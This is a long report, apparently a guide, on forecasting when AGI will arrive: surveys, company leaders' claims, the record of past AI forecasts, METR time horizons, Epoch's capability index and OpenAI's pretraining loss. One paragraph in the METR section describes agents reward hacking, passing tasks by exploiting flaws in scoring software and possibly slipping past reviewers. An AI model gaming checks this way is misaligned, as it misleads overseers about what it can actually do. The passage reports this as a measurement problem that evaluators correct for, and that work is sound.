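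Other groups have answered the same four-part question, and their answers vary greatly depending on who is forecasting. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. A year later Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Both used the same definition, so the gap of nearly two decades must come from the people and the timing. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, and 80,000 Hours says the 2022 group knew less about AI. People who already think AI is important are more likely to join Samotsvety or forecast on Metaculus, which probably makes both groups' dates earlier than those of equally skilled forecasters with other interests. All of these groups earned their reputations on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years, and success at those may not carry over to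 a technology without precedent.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are also less informative about distant dates, because traders must tie up money until the contracts pay. Suppose one contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI has arrived, the opposite contract pays $1 if it has not, and the two together cost $1. A trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance, and who could earn 4% a year on a safe investment, would value either contract at only about 29 cents today, because 29 cents would grow to 50 cents in 14 years. The trader will buy the first contract if it costs less than 29 cents, and the opposite contract if the first costs more than 71 cents. Between those prices the trader has no reason to buy either, so a market price of 35 or 65 cents would be weak evidence of what traders believe. Metaculus avoids this problem because its users do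 not tie up money, but they also have little to gain from a forecast that nobody can score for many years.

### Leaders and staff of AI companies

Heads of AI companies give the earliest dates, usually in interviews and without probabilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 counting from October 2026. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031, although news outlets disagree about the earlier figures. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Most workers would fail that test, so this standard is in one respect far higher than LEAP's.

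Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a different definition at Davos in January 2025. According to Kanchwala, he predicted that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, a window that opens in January 2027. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more useful kind of prediction because it included both a date and a probability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records that Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This is not a forecast of AGI, because such a system would not have to be good at law or medicine.

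AI company leaders have seen models that the public has not, and they know what their companies plan to train next. But predicting rapid progress helps them raise money and hire staff, and few people start an AGI company unless they think AGI is near. 80,000 Hours concludes that progress will probably be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Based on forecasts from the past 18 months, Todd (2026) suggests in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when a company leader promises something in six months, it is best to expect it in six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's window in the same way gives a range from 2028 to 2035. A correction based on short-term forecasts may not suit a long-term one, but the adjusted range is probably a better guide than his original statement.

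For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when this automation would happen, and academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more, they may have chosen their employer because they already held these views, or working there may have persuaded them. Twenty-five interviews are too few to tell which.

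### Comparing the forecasts

The LEAP dates below are the overall ones, after removing the condition that the panel recognises AGI before 2100.

| Forecast | Answers from | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2023 | Early 2030s | 2047 | Quote it with the date for full automation, and give more weight to changes between waves |
| LEAP experts, panel agrees AGI exists | April–May 2026 | About 2042 | About 2057 | Start here for non-physical work, then adjust for news since May |
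| Metaculus, four-part test | February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Check which of the four conditions is still unmet before applying the date to jobs |
| Hassabis, full range of human cognition | October 2026 | Not given | 2028–2029, with no probability | Convert "years from now" into calendar years and treat it as an early estimate |

The 50% dates in the column refer to four different events, so a forecaster should estimate how each group would have answered the question of interest before averaging the dates. Someone forecasting the O*NET question, for example, might move the LEAP date earlier, because the O*NET question requires only the median professional's standard and does not require success in every occupation. The Metaculus date needs two adjustments, an earlier one because the O*NET question doesn't require a robot and a later one because it adds long and varied office tasks.

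The forecasts are also less independent than they look. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Eli Lifland, a leader of Samotsvety, is among those at the AI Futures Project who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Prominent forecasters also read each other's work and react to the same model releases. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts from 2023 onwards, most of them by named researchers. During 2025, several moved later, including those of Lifland, Amodei and Metaculus, and only Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved earlier, which FutureSearch connects with rapid progress at Anthropic. When so many forecasts move in the same direction within a few months, the forecasters are mostly responding to the same news, and anyone who has already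 accounted for that news should not count each revision as further evidence.

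## Checking how accurate past AI forecasts have been

A forecast of AGI fails if its date passes without AGI, or if AGI arrives long before the forecaster thought likely. Most current forecasts are years away from either outcome, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Accuracy can still be partly checked using the many old predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, and the many forecasts of smaller things, such as test scores and company revenue, that have come due.

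### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, and it was wrong on either date. Muehlhauser also read the surrounding text, in which Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving, so he was predicting what machines would be able to do rather than an economy without human workers.

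The most quoted failed forecast is less reliably sourced. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". A better example is Minsky's own 1967 statement that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine capable of explosive scientific progress would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate 16 years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

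Other researchers of the time were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed more than 60 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Their median of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys (Grace 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). The survey contradicts the common story that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in 20 years. Still, roughly three-fifths of respondents expected it by 2022, a date that has passed.

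### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace such anecdotes with data. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a probability distribution reached 50%, and the median member's answer for a group. If someone had predicted AI slightly below or above human level, he used that date unchanged.

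The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by 50 years. Many predictions still clustered at 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 coded as "expert" and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They found little support for the theory that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

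Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the comparison between experts and others rests on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Good and several others were counted in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ. People working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

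The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1980 prediction that AI was 40 years away could not be among the 15. And the data set is small, especially for the early decades. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, which uses an edited version of the data, has only six predictions from before 1980. All six predicted a shorter wait for AI than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

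There is still reason to discount dates that people volunteer in public, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and near dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the median date is less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys, and about two decades earlier when the forecasters come from an optimistic group. Those guesses predate modern language models, and nobody has tested them against the arrival of AGI.

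### The Brier score and the 2022 tournament

Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a more exact test. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

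In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with prizes for accuracy and for good written reasoning. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. One was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, with the Brier penalty for each row if it is treated as a yes-or-no question.

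| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Penalty | Domain experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the 2025 Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse on every row. The four errors are not independent, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who didn't foresee that improvement would have gotten all four wrong.

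Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Scepticism about new technology was therefore reasonable in general, although it led to inaccurate forecasts about AI. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

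### Forecasts of progress in 2025 and 2026

Since then, most errors have been in the same direction. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
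| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, others lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | Above 3 hours by May 2026 | Most too slow; Todd's on track |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Leading AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | Todd $225 billion | Not yet settled | Possibly too fast |
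| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% | Somewhat too slow |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Researchers' median about 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too slow |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most expected none | None | Held up |

FrontierMath contains original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems. The 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes 80% of the time. Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its current rate.

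The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. It came from a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers about problems on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd did little better. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which earns a Brier penalty of about 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. The public forecasts on Metaculus were also too late. The median for its question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people contributed, and the question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

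Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a move from 2% to 4% corresponds to a later move from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

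The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecast became outdated while the panel was still answering. When the wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

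Even very good forecasters have made this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 people in a contest on AI progress in 2025, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long, and for the same reason it may never be possible to check forecasts like Cotra's precisely.

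However, the contest in which Cotra did so well complicates the claim that nearly everyone was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that its median entrant was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks:

- On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%.
- On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is the score of human experts, the forecast was 1.1 and the result 1.13.
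- On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the forecast of 88% was too fast, since the best model reached 80.9%.
- On OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and Cybench (cybersecurity), the forecasts were 13 and 20 percentage points too low.

The entrants were mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, so they may have been more inclined than most to expect fast progress. They also had some luck with timing, because those who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model could take it into account. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, those who answered before the announcement had a median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 exceeded before 2025 began. Outside the benchmarks, the group expected three leading companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans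 to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share.

### Misses by company leaders

Company leaders have more often predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After six months, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. Mowshowitz attributed the miss both to models that were not good enough and to the assumption that programmers everywhere would adopt them at once.

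AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this among four misses in five settled predictions. Company leaders also made two of the other missed predictions. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than average. Leaders have sometimes been right when others were dismissive. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

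### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over to AGI

Todd's results suggest that many people have been underestimating AI, which gives them some reason to move their AGI dates earlier. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 because they thought AI would struggle with mathematics for decades no longer has that reason. The errors also extend beyond tests to revenue, which depends on customers finding the product worth paying for. The forecasters who gave AI a better chance in 2022 also expected AGI sooner. The tournament's domain experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

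The experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted both groups equally should raise the weight on the experts from 50% to 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3), or 79%. The combined chance of AGI by 2030 then rises from 5% to about 7%. More benchmark surprises would push it closer to the experts' forecast of 9% but never above it, because a weighted average of two forecasts cannot exceed the higher one. Going above 9% requires a direct argument that AI's progress makes AGI more likely than even the experts believed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) shows that only five domain experts answered that question, so the 9% is itself fragile.

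The calculation also assumes that groups that forecast benchmarks accurately are more trustworthy about AGI, but the direct evidence for that is poor. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. In the 2025 contest, entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. These results would make sense if people expect similar scores but disagree about what those scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much closer benchmark progress brings AGI. Most benchmarks use tidy tasks with quick feedback, so a forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about the untidy work that makes up most jobs. The absence of large effects on GDP and employment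 could mean that benchmark progress carries over poorly to such work, but slow adoption would explain it equally well.

Long-range answers can also be too unstable to test. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. The two questions define AGI differently, but even if the forecasters scored well on the Olympiad question, we could not use that score to decide which answer to believe.

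Todd's exercise has further limits as a test. Todd chose the questions, scored forecasts that included Todd's own, and counted some informal statements from March 2025 alongside formal predictions. Todd does report the failures, including two large misses among five formal forecasts, but someone who believed in slow progress might have chosen more questions about robots or office work. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already be shown to be too low, because record scores do not fall. It could not yet be shown to be too high, which is why Todd's $225 billion forecast remains open. Scoring before the deadline will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. For AGI the bias is reversed, because until AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong.

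A track record is therefore most useful when it covers the same kind of question over a similar period. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on the short-term political and economic questions that made superforecasters' reputations, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists how far that skill declines on less traditional questions as an unsolved problem. A forecaster predicting AI progress over the next year or two should be able to do better than someone who just extends the trend, which most forecasters in the tournament could not do in 2022.

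## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

Extending a trend as far as AGI requires a measure with no upper limit, but benchmark scores stop at 100%. METR's time horizon has no such limit in principle, because it measures the length of tasks AI can complete, in human working time, and tasks can always be longer. Wiblin calls the chart of it "maybe the most-watched graph in AI".

### How METR measures a time horizon

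A time horizon describes the difficulty of the work an agent can do, in hours of human effort, rather than how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is a two-hour task.
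2. The agent gets essentially the same instructions and tools and attempts each task six times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope of this line gives the doubling time.

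In an analysis of the method's assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

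A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR first measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

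### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* days, it will reach a longer length *H* after *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) days. The value of *D* depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the measurements, gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

A forecaster might start from the 16-hour time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so 16 hours is a lower bound. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. The 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 5.7 doublings short of a working month.

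| Models included | Doubling time | Month-long task at 50% success | Month-long task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 | September 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |

If the true horizon in April was 32 hours, every date in the 50% column moves one doubling time earlier, so June 2027 becomes February 2027. Changing the target from month-long to year-long tasks delays the original June 2027 date by only about 15 months, to October 2028, because a working year is twelve times as long as a working month and the horizon doubles every 131 days.

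These dates apply to software tasks of a certain length. To derive a date for AGI from them, a forecaster needs a separate argument about what length of software task, if any, corresponds to AGI.

### Success rates above 80%

An employer who wants to leave work to AI unsupervised needs a success rate far above 50%. The same two measurements show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required rate rises. Since 3.1 hours is 19% of 16 hours, (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 0.19, so β is about 0.84. The formula then gives a horizon of about 70 minutes at 90% success, 30 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%.

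METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 4-minute figure is an extrapolation from the curve, and small changes in the data can change such figures a lot. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over two hours. Under the formula, those changes raise the 99% horizon from about 20 seconds to about 4 minutes. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the failures on easy tasks had been making the whole curve shallower.

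METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% ones. If so, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by nearly eight doublings, or almost three years at 131 days each. An AI that completes month-long software tasks 99% of the time would then arrive around April 2030, compared with June 2027 for one that completes them 50% of the time.

### Errors that move the date and errors that change the pace

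Some errors multiply every model's horizon by about the same factor, which shifts every forecast date by a fixed amount but doesn't change the doubling time. Missing context is probably one such error. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the code well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, all the horizons would be ten times too long. Models would then reach month-long tasks 3.3 doublings later, a delay of about 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

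The human completion times are also rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a difference that could change the doubling time.

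Time horizons and how fast they grow both depend on the type of task. METR's tasks are nearly all self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI also does worse on messy tasks, and the software trend cannot show when it will do as well on them.

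Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find these runs, and corrects the scores. If newer models are better at finding flaws that the reviewers miss, the measured doubling time will be too short, and progress will look faster than it is.

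Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress. This can't explain the later growth from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

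Changing the test can also change the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1*, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed.

METR changed the test again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical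 arguments. A forecaster who switches to the new tasks also needs older models' scores on those tasks, because adding the new results to the old trend line would combine the effect of changing the test with any change in AI capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the faster trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a broader range of capabilities than the time horizon. The research group Epoch AI calculates it from about 40 benchmarks, using a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Further equal increases in ability might raise the score to 73%, 88% and 95%, so a small gain near the top of a benchmark can represent as much progress as a large gain in the middle. Two systems tested on different benchmarks can still be compared on the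 same scale if enough other systems were tested on both. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Nobody knows what ECI score would amount to AGI, so the index is better for detecting changes in the pace of AI progress than for predicting when AGI will arrive. A record score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

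The pace did change in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier types, gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

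Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic rewards work best, so the faster pace may not extend to other work. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Their forecasts differ little over six months but enormously over five years, so the data are a poor guide to the trend's long-run shape.

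### Whether Claude Mythos began a faster trend

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI for its Claude models. Scores rose steadily for two years, and then Mythos Preview brought about six months of progress in three. If progress has permanently sped up, AGI dates extrapolated from the old rate are too late. Wiblin argued in July that the jump probably came from the model's size, not from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Mythos is thought to be about five times as large as earlier Claude Opus models, and larger models usually perform better, so Anthropic may have trained a model of that size earlier than the trend implied. Its successor, two months later, improved only at the old rate, even though Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, when companies train a new largest model, with progress at the old rate in between, but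 he cautioned that two data points so close together could not establish whether the rate had changed.

Newer evidence suggests a faster rate. In November, METR published an assessment based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

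A single jump is unlikely to produce that result. If Mythos added three extra months of progress and everything else continued at the old rate, the year to October 2026 would contain 15 months of progress. That is 1.25 times the old rate, just below the bottom of METR's interval. A second unusually large model in the same year could make up some of the difference.

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

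Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A faster rate now seems more likely than a jump caused by model size, but the interval is wide enough that the new pace may be only slightly above the old one.

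### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks test finished products, so their scores combine gains from pretraining with gains from post-training, reasoning and scaffolding. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of pretraining alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

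The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity, and it records how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model sees "I really like" and gives a probability for "chocolate", the word that actually follows. If that probability is 25%, the loss for the word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over *N* tokens:

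*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main values. The right-hand column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

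| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the data for METR, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A further fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

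Pretraining loss may also not reflect large gains in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. METR's time horizon rose about a hundredfold between the same two models, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours, mostly because of post-training and reasoning. Pretraining is now improving quickly as well, which gives developers a second source of progress and is a reason to expect the fast trends on other measures to last longer.

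The exact ratio of seven may be unreliable. The sample is small and contains only code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the graph understates the progress made before 2026 and exaggerates the later acceleration. Most importantly, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so OpenAI's expectations of what models will be able to do at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 are a guess, even if the loss itself is easy to extrapolate.

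### Choosing the fitting window

The three doubling times in the first table differ only in the start date of the trend line, yet the dates they predict for month-long tasks are a year apart. A long window includes more models, so one odd result has little effect, but its trend partly reflects methods that developers no longer use. A short window reflects current methods, but noise or a temporary gain may look like a lasting trend.

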